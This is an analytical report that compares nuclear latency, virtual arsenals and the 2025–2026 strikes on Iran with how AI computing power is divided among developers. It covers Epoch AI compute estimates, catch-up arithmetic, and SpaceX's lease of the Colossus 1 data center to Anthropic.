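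Latency works somewhat differently in bargaining than in deterrence. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argued that a state seeking concessions from Washington can have too much latency as well as too little. Its threat to build a bomb isn't credible if it has too little, but if it has too much, there is no point in making concessions because nobody believes its promise to stop. Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), examined attempts by Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to bargain this way, and concluded that such bargaining works best around the point where a country is becoming able to produce fissile material.

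Case studies show what negotiators thought better than voting data does, but Volpe studied only four countries. He chose ones that had tried to use their latency, so the book shows less about countries that did not try, or about latency as a defense against attack. Fuhrmann is more optimistic than Volpe about states that can already produce fissile material. He thinks they can still reassure others by complying with the Nonproliferation Treaty and avoiding work that is useful only for weapons.

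### Virtual arsenals and the race to rebuild

Some advocates of disarmament wanted to put every nuclear power in Japan's position. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would still expect nuclear retaliation, only later, and nobody could start a nuclear war by accident with disassembled weapons. Michael Mazarr developed the idea in the 1990s as "virtual nuclear arsenals". He saw enormous potential in it, though he admitted in 1997 that the thinking behind it was still rudimentary.

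The economist Thomas Schelling had already described the main problem in 1962. Suppose two rivals can each rebuild in 60 days, and one starts ten days before the other. For ten days it has the only bombs in the world, and it can threaten its rival or destroy the plants where the rival is still working. Each government therefore has a reason to start rebuilding as soon as it suspects the other might, even if both would prefer to stay disarmed. Schelling thought a government might even start a war with whatever weapons it had, to stop its opponent from mobilizing first. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he predicted that every crisis in such a world would become a nuclear crisis.

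The strategist Herman Kahn called such a contest a "mobilization war". Waltz rejected virtual arsenals for much the same reason. Knorr saw starting to mobilize as a threat, but with virtual arsenals that threat might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

The seriousness of this objection depends on how much a ten-day lead matters. If a single strike can end the rival's rebuilding, the lead could decide the war. If the rival has spread its plants and material over many protected sites, it will finish anyway and can then retaliate, so the lead matters much less. Making both sides faster would not clearly help. If rebuilding took six days instead of 60, a head start would be shorter, but so would the time for negotiation. No nuclear powers have tried the arrangement, so the argument rests on logic rather than experience.

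### The strikes on Iran

There are precedents for preventive attacks on latent states, but not for races to rebuild. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb. Iran is now the most important example.

The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. According to Zimmt's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), Iran spent decades seeking the ability to build a bomb without building one, expecting this to deter attacks with fewer drawbacks than having one. The 2015 nuclear agreement was meant to keep Iran a year away from a weapon. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview, the analyst Eric Brewer said the United States worried that Iran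 might use a shorter timeline to deter or coerce it.

The United States left the agreement in 2018. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 20% and then 60%. Its power reactor uses 4.5%, and weapons need about 90%. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Iran was probably trying to pressure Washington into a new deal. Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% reached 440.9 kg, which the IAEA's director general said could be enough for up to ten bombs.

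In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. Turning that uranium into a weapon would have taken months at least, so Iran was further from a bomb than the enrichment estimate alone suggested. American intelligence also believed that Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered his country to build one, according to The Mitzpeh's *The Iran-Israel War* (2025).

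Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared only the day before the attack. A second American and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026. It killed Khamenei, as Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported, and attacked nuclear facilities again.

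Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, concluded that Iran's latency had failed to deter major attacks, and that from 2023 to 2025 Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The second finding is only a correlation, because during those years Israel also weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Iran would therefore have become easier to attack even with a smaller nuclear program. But its nuclear plants were among the main targets, and Israel's stated reason for going to war was to stop a bomb, so Iran's visible capacity gave its enemies a reason to act before it could mobilize.

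This is compatible with Fuhrmann's theory, since Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60% had made its restraint hard to believe. That defense would be more convincing if analysts could say in advance how much reassurance is enough. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from latency. All three are American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from latency.

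The strikes have also made Iran's capacity harder to assess. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% and did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Michael Eisenstadt, in an analysis reported by Iran International, thought the strikes could strengthen Iranian advocates of a bomb. But he thought they might also make it more attractive to keep the option of building one without doing so, because Iran is so exposed to sabotage and air attack.

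### When latency restrained others

Latent capacity can restrain a rival only if the rival knows about it and takes it into account. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium, which in the early 1980s could have built a bomb in about the same time. Argentina had an active program to produce fissile material, and other governments worried about an Argentine bomb. Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and there is no sign that anyone still worried about a Belgian one.

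Intelligence services have to establish not only that a state's nuclear plants exist but also how far work on each component of a weapon has progressed and what the government intends (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordo were widely known in 2025, but observers disagreed about what Iran meant to do with them.

The conversion also has to be quick compared with the threat. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to have a bomb by April 1991, but the coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February. In the UCLA talk, Fuhrmann said that a state facing an invasion that could quickly topple its government would benefit from latency only if its bomb was probably within days of completion. No estimate for Japan is that short. Being able to build a bomb in a year might be enough to influence a rival in a dispute that lasts a decade.

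Finally, the capacity has to be hard to destroy. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Syria's in 2007, and in each case most of the important capacity was at one site. Brazil would be harder to attack because it has nine sensitive nuclear facilities across four of its states. Centrifuges are also easy to move, and one Iraqi scientist buried parts of an enrichment system in his garden. Even a successful attack leaves the scientists' knowledge intact, so a state can rebuild in a few years.

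Protection that stops one attacker may not stop another. Iran built its Fordo plant about 300 feet under a mountain, which made it very difficult for Israel to destroy alone. The United States had heavier bombs designed to reach buried targets and dropped them on Fordo in June 2025.

These conditions are hard to meet together. A state that opens its plants to inspectors makes its capacity known, but it also shows an enemy which sites to attack. Shortening the time needed to build a bomb makes the state's threat more serious but its promise of restraint less believable. Japan has met these conditions for decades, with inspectors in its plants and American forces on its territory. Iran also had inspectors, but it had no ally willing to fight for it.

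## How computing power is divided among AI developers

Nobody inspects AI developers to count the chips they use, although international inspectors did monitor Iran's enrichment plants. The best public figures are estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on company filings, news reports and satellite images. They cover five of the largest developers at the end of December 2025 and include compute for research, training and inference.

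| Developer | Compute in use (H100e, median) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order, because their ranges overlap almost completely. OpenAI was almost certainly well ahead of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. OpenAI's median is 2.8 times SpaceXAI's, so the differences among these five are far smaller than the twentyfold gap between the two imaginary developers at the start of this report. Smaller developers are further behind.

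### Owning, renting and using chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs receive part of their parent companies' chips, and SpaceXAI mostly uses chips that belong to SpaceX. A ranking by chips owned would therefore look very different from a ranking by chips used. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025 and OpenAI owned almost none, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI probably used similar amounts.

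Renting lets a developer expand without building anything, but it ties up the owner's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an industry estimate that five years is a typical length for a large cloud contract. A cloud company that wanted to mobilize all its chips for its own model would have to break such contracts or wait for them to end.

Some chips run a developer's model but aren't under the developer's control. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, using an amount of compute equal to perhaps as much as a quarter of what OpenAI rents. OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI includes similar chips in Anthropic's total, where they make up about a tenth of the compute, because Anthropic pays for them. The table therefore slightly understates OpenAI's lead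 over Anthropic in compute that each company can direct.

### How Epoch AI made the estimates

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, and converted gigawatts into H100e using each chip's power needs. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. If they do, OpenAI had fewer chips. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the first estimate.

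The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened the range because OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e by itself, which makes a total above a million plausible. Reported spending fits the estimate less well, because Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

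For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplied three numbers:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% installed × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million.

The last number is the least certain. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business, but DeepMind's portion of each half is largely guesswork, and its overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The calculation for Meta is similar, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the lab's share "vibe-sy". The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published details of its two large Colossus data centers. They held about 554,000 H100e, and other sites added perhaps 61,000. The total in the documentation's model is slightly higher, at 635,000, because the model allows for a chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

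All five figures measure the chips available to a developer, including any that sat idle.

### The reserve outside the five developers

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100e were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably used less than half of the compute in operation.

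The later estimates in the table are consistent with this, though only just at the lower end. Their medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. But slow installation would also reduce the developers' total, because Google and Meta would have fewer working chips. Roughly six to ten million H100e were therefore running outside the five developers. Another four to eight million were between the chip maker and a working data center. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. However, overheating racks reportedly delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

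A few companies own most of this reserve. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The owners rent many of these chips to smaller AI developers and other businesses. Some chips run open-weight models, and others generate images and video or support work in biology and robotics. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that large models now power many of these systems and that the systems are probably very profitable. Nobody has published a full breakdown of how the chips are used.

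Google and Meta could mobilize part of the reserve without anyone else's consent. Epoch AI's median assumptions imply that about 0.7 million H100e at Google served neither DeepMind nor cloud customers, and that Meta used about 0.8 million for its core business. Either amount exceeds SpaceXAI's entire supply in December 2025. Moving these chips to a frontier model could be quick where the software is ready, but it would damage the advertising business that pays for them, which at Meta brings in more than $200 billion a year.

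Other followers would have to compete for chips that already have users, because there is no large stock of idle working chips. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reserve therefore resembles the American car factories of 1941, which were busy making cars, more than the underused aircraft plants of 1938. A follower can outbid the current users, or a government can order them to free up chips.

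The reserve may also shrink as a share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling it each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Late followers would then have much less to rent and would depend on how fast factories could make new chips. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can last, since annual spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

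### Growth during 2026

The December 2025 figures are now a year old, which is a long time in this industry. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes they are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

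Individual suppliers can grow much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its third-quarter shipments totaled two million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The developers have been buying at a similar pace. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. SpaceX's two main sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, but SpaceX then leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, leaving only about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. The ranking in the table may therefore have changed already.

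### How long catching up takes

Suppose a follower has 0.615 million H100e and a leader has 1.743 million, the medians for SpaceXAI and OpenAI. Let *F* and *L* be these starting amounts, and let *f* and *l* be the factors by which the two fleets grow each year. After *t* years the follower has *F* × *f*ᵗ and the leader has *L* × *l*ᵗ. The two are equal when (*f*/*l*)ᵗ = *L*/*F*, so the time to parity is

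*t* = ln(*L*/*F*) / ln(*f*/*l*).

Here *L*/*F* is 2.8. If the follower quadruples its compute every year and the leader's compute stays constant, *t* = ln 2.8 / ln 4, or about nine months. If the leader's compute also grows, tripling every year, *t* = ln 2.8 / ln(4/3), or about 3.6 years.

| Follower's yearly growth | Leader's yearly growth | Time to parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | none | 9 months |
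| 5× | 3× | 2.0 years |
| 4× | 3× | 3.6 years |
| 4× | 3.5× | 7.8 years |
| 4× | 4× | never |

The time a follower needs to match the leader's compute depends much more on the difference between their growth rates than on the starting gap. Epoch AI's ranges imply that the leader has between 1.8 and 4.0 times the follower's compute. If the follower's compute grows 4× a year and the leader's grows 3×, parity takes between two and five years. Raising only the leader's growth to 3.5× adds more than four years.

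In absolute terms, the follower falls further behind before it catches up. In the 3.6-year case, the gap grows from 1.1 million H100e to 7.7 million after three years, even though the follower has a higher growth rate throughout. At parity each side has about 93 million H100e, more than four times all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A follower could have trouble buying that many at any price, so when the formula gives a catch-up time of several years, the estimate is probably too short. Over short periods, growth is also less smooth than the formula predicts, since a single lease can add hundreds of thousands of H100e at once.

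OpenAI's lead over SpaceXAI in computing power widened in 2025. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024 put OpenAI at 384,000 H100e and SpaceXAI at 203,000, a ratio of 1.9. Over the next year SpaceXAI roughly tripled its compute, but OpenAI's grew about four and a half times, and the ratio rose to 2.8.

Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, from about 209,000 H100 equivalents, and OpenAI went from having 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic to 1.5 times as much. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has lately been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI about 16 months after December 2025, in the spring of 2027. Falling chip prices would not change this date if both companies benefited equally, because the ratio between their growth rates would stay the same.

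### Why equal weights leave a gap

A follower that obtains the leader's weights still has fewer chips to run them on. If both developers in the example used the same share of their compute for inference, the leader could run 2.8 times as many copies.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run. Li and Bye projected how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, and multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip could run. The longer study behind their article estimates that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model.

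A more efficient model can therefore increase the number of agents at least elevenfold, far more than the 2.8-fold gap in chips. A follower that accepts a somewhat weaker model could run more agents than a leader that uses only its best one. This might be enough for tasks that the weaker model does well. But the leader can also run a more efficient model, and if the follower's model has open weights, the leader can download it.

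The type of chip matters too. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6 times. Li's measure of capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. A follower that buys the newest hardware could therefore gain on a leader with an older fleet faster than a count in H100e suggests, while a follower that can get only older chips may be further behind than that count suggests.

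The follower can also divide its chips differently. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute, or about 0.87 million H100e, for inference in 2025. If the follower in the example stopped all research and training, it could use all 0.615 million of its H100e for inference, and the leader's advantage would fall from 2.8 times to 1.4 times. The leader could restore the original ratio by making the same switch.

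## Colossus 1: a data center built in months and leased within weeks

Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 AI chips. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, built it in 2024 and had the first 100,000 chips running in about four months. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and in May it leased the whole site to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic expected to have all of the chips, which were already working, within a month.

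### How xAI built it

xAI had reason to want its own data center. In 2024 OpenAI took computing capacity originally intended for Musk, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. People told xAI that building would take 24 months, and the company decided to run the project itself. On September 2, 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100s online that weekend, 122 days after starting.

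The 122 days cover only the first half of the expansion. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. But its timeline runs 276 days, from breaking ground in May 2024 to reaching 200,000 chips in February 2025. The two advertised periods total 214 days, so they leave out about two months of the project. The 276 days are the better guide to how long a 200,000-chip site takes to build. That is still very fast, since Ford needed nearly four times as long to reach full output at Willow Run.

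xAI saved time on the building by using the shell of an old factory. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That benchmark is for undeveloped land, so part of the difference comes from the factory and not from better management. However, xAI did get faster with practice. It brought the first chips at its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, online in 91 days.

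Electricity was harder, because a large new grid connection can take years, so xAI ran gas turbines on site. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, says the turbines at first had neither pollution controls nor permits under the Clean Air Act, which xAI avoided by classifying them as temporary. He also mentions credible reports linking the site to more hospital admissions related to poor air quality. Another developer can't count on regulators and neighbors to accept such turbines, although a government in a hurry could waive the rules.

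The chips took little time to install. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If training started near the end of the 122 days, xAI spent more than 100 days getting the building, power and cooling ready. Musk planned to double the site within months, but that depended on obtaining 50,000 H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. xAI installed whatever generation it could get, and by 2026 the site had a mixture of three.

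Colossus was built quickly for some of the same reasons that aircraft plants were extended quickly in 1940. The building already existed, and xAI was willing to pay for everything at once. xAI also had an advantage over Ford, because other companies had already made the complicated part.

### How Anthropic got it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. The company had planned for tenfold annual growth. At 80-fold a year, demand roughly triples each quarter, while at tenfold it multiplies by about 1.8, so after one quarter Anthropic had about 70% more demand than it had planned for. It restricted how much customers could use Claude, and many complained.

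Anthropic had signed several much larger compute deals, but most of that capacity was still months or years away. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists nearly one gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026 and five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Colossus 1 offered more than 300 megawatts within the month. On the day it announced the lease, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It also stopped lowering some of those users' limits at busy times.

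The negotiations seem to have been quick too. In February Musk publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic". He later said he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff the week before the announcement and been impressed.

Anthropic could start using the chips quickly because it already ran Claude on Nvidia's chips, as well as on Amazon's and Google's. A developer whose software ran only on Google's chips would have had to adapt it first.

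The lease expanded during May and June as SpaceX added chips, and by June it covered about 325,000 in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In November Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That would be more than 30 times the original capacity of Colossus 1, but there is no sign yet of a contract.

### The price and the right to leave

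Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. That works out as

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 chips × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per chip per hour.

The $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays looks high. Analysts at Mirae Asset, a South Korean investment bank, used estimated market rates for each type of chip to calculate that Colossus 1 could earn $5 to 6 billion a year, or $2.60 to $3.10 an hour for each of its 220,000 chips. Anthropic's payment also covers about 105,000 newer, more powerful chips in Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 accounts for $6 billion of the total, each Colossus 2 chip costs nearly $10 an hour, more than three times the Colossus 1 rate. Epoch AI also suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium. These per-chip prices are rough, since the total includes storage and networking and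 the bank was only estimating market rates.

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By November the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic filings cited in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivery in December 2026, after which the monthly bill will be about $3.1 billion.

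Either company can leave before the full three years are up. The original agreements let either side leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk said this was SpaceX's idea, writing, "I thought we might need the compute back at some point" (quoted in Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). The companies later postponed the earliest exit, so neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The capacity is therefore secure until about April 2027 under the first agreement and the end of May 2027 under the second.

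Musk also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison noted that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, which gives Anthropic an unusual supply risk.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

It is odd for an AI developer to lease its first big data center to a competitor. One possible reason is the site's mix of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the Mirae Asset analysts estimated that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the much faster GB200s. In a big training run, the chips divide up each step of the calculation and exchange results before any can begin the next step, so the fast chips spend part of their time waiting for the slow ones. Inference suffers less from this because each copy of the model needs only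 a few chips.

The analysts linked this mixture to a report that xAI was getting only 11% of the theoretical computing power of its chips. Even Google and Meta typically get only a little over 40%, so the figure doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. But 11% is very low, and different chip speeds probably can't explain the whole shortfall. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as about 300,000 H100e. If all 220,000 chips ran no faster than an H100, the site would deliver 220,000 H100e, or 73% of its potential. Waiting for slow chips would then reduce a normal 40% to about 29%. The rest of the shortfall must have another cause, such as network trouble, poor software or a lack of work.

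Some evidence points to network trouble. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. There is also evidence that Colossus 1 had too little work. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Grok's user base never grew large enough to use Colossus 1's capacity, though Axios was unsure how much of the 11% came from weak demand.

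Mirae Asset was also one of the banks selling SpaceX's shares, so it had an interest in presenting the lease as a sensible use of the site. The idea that the chips suited inference better than training is still plausible, because Musk said SpaceX had already moved training to Colossus 2, where the chips are more uniform. A follower that buys whatever chips it can find may likewise end up with a fleet better suited to inference.

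### What speed cost Anthropic

Anthropic pays more for chips it needs at short notice. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic said in its filing that these commitments cost "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts.

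| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The filing doesn't give the size of the premium, but we can guess it from the table. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion on it in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. If short-term prices caused the entire difference, the compute that cost $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 50%. The real premium could be lower, because Anthropic may also have bought capacity ahead of demand, or higher, because the second-quarter bill already included some short-term compute.

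The SpaceX lease was probably a large part of the $5.0 billion, since at the original rate it would have cost $3.75 billion for the quarter. But Anthropic does not break down its short-term spending by supplier, and press reports have also linked its lower margins to smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale.

Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the company also took $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so expensive compute alone did not cause the loss. The fall in the adjusted margin, which excludes the donations and stock-based pay, is better evidence of what the chips cost.

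The premium may well have been worth paying. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in one quarter, and it could hardly have served all the extra usage without more chips. Compute costs had also taken a larger share of revenue before the lease, at 71% in the first quarter, according to Quartz. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper, dedicated data centers as they open.

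### How long each layer takes

The two mobilizations at Colossus, together with estimates for slower projects, give a rough idea of how long mobilization takes. The research institute RAND drew on sources that estimate 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant.

| Step | Time | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips that are already running | Weeks | Anthropic expected 220,000 chips within a month |
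| Install delivered chips in a finished data center | Weeks to three months | 19 days for the first part of Colossus 1; CoreWeave's experience in 2025 |
| Equip an existing building | Four months for 100,000 chips, nine for 200,000 | xAI's timeline for Colossus 1 |
| Build a data center | 1.25 to 5.5 years | RAND's sources |
| Build a chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years | RAND's sources |

A developer can be quick at one step only if somebody has already finished the slower ones. Anthropic got its chips within weeks because xAI had spent nine months equipping the building, and xAI could equip it that quickly because the chip plants were already running. A follower that had to start by building a chip plant could build the data center at the same time, but it would still need at least as long as the chip plant took, plus a few months to make and install the chips.

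Few owners could lease out 220,000 chips at once. Anthropic needed one with a huge, barely used site, and such sites are rare when demand is strong.

Anthropic's projects have been slower when no such site was available. The company announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected with it. About $15 billion was for five data centers with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment, and about $35 billion was for Google's AI chips. The lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. They had agreed to much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

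Epoch AI concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Sites with a large power connection and permits were scarcer, and Anthropic's partner Fluidstack worked with several developers at once to get enough of them. The loans are encouraging for followers with a good credit rating, or with a supplier willing to guarantee their debts as Google and Broadcom did for this plan. Lenders would probably be more cautious with a follower that had neither.

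### Could a follower rely on renting?

Renting moves chips from one developer to another without adding any. When SpaceX leased out Colossus 1, Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100e and SpaceX's own AI developers lost the same amount. Renting doesn't help followers as a group when one of them leases out the chips. Anthropic already had nearly twice as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, so the lease widened the gap between them.

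If Grok really was using the chips badly, the lease increased the useful work they did, even though the number of chips stayed the same. Rent can also pay for construction. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in November that SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. But construction takes months, so in a crisis lasting weeks a follower would be competing for a nearly fixed supply.

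The leader would probably have the advantage in that competition. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. If a rival with a weaker model earned half as much from each chip, it would earn only 86 cents for every dollar spent on compute at the same prices. It could outbid the leader only with money from investors, a government or another business. At the price in the original SpaceX lease, a million chips would cost about $46 billion a year. A large state or technology company could afford that, but most followers could not.

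Owners can also refuse to rent out their chips. SpaceX rents to Anthropic while developing a rival model, and Google and Amazon, which supply much of Anthropic's other compute, also develop their own models. These companies would have the strongest reason to keep their chips for themselves when AI became decisive. Ninety days' notice is too short for a tenant to build a replacement under any of the estimates for new data centers, and even xAI needed 91 days for the first part of Colossus 2.

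The same clause gives SpaceX, the owner, a reserve of computing power. Once the locked period ends, SpaceX can get back all of the leased chips in about three months, far sooner than it could build a site of the same size. Its prospectus says the arrangement lets it reassign the capacity to its own projects. In November, after news that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back, though he expected Anthropic to want more.

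Owners can also promise more chips than they have. Google, too, signed a contract for SpaceX's chips, with a deadline of September 30, 2026. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, pointed out that SpaceX had to finish new capacity by then, risk losing some or all of the contract, or serve Google with chips that Anthropic was already leasing. A follower with a contract for future chips may therefore have to compete for them with a customer the owner prefers.

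### Why compute did not put xAI in the lead

When Colossus opened in 2024, Musk called it the most powerful AI training system in the world. Building quickly was not enough to make xAI one of the leaders by 2026, but it did catch up in some respects. SpaceX's prospectus states that Grok matched the best models on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, within two years of the first Grok model, and that other developers took longer.

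But Grok attracted far less business than this suggests. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment that year. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's features in early 2026, mostly for free, judging by the revenue. Serving them did not require all the chips xAI had bought.

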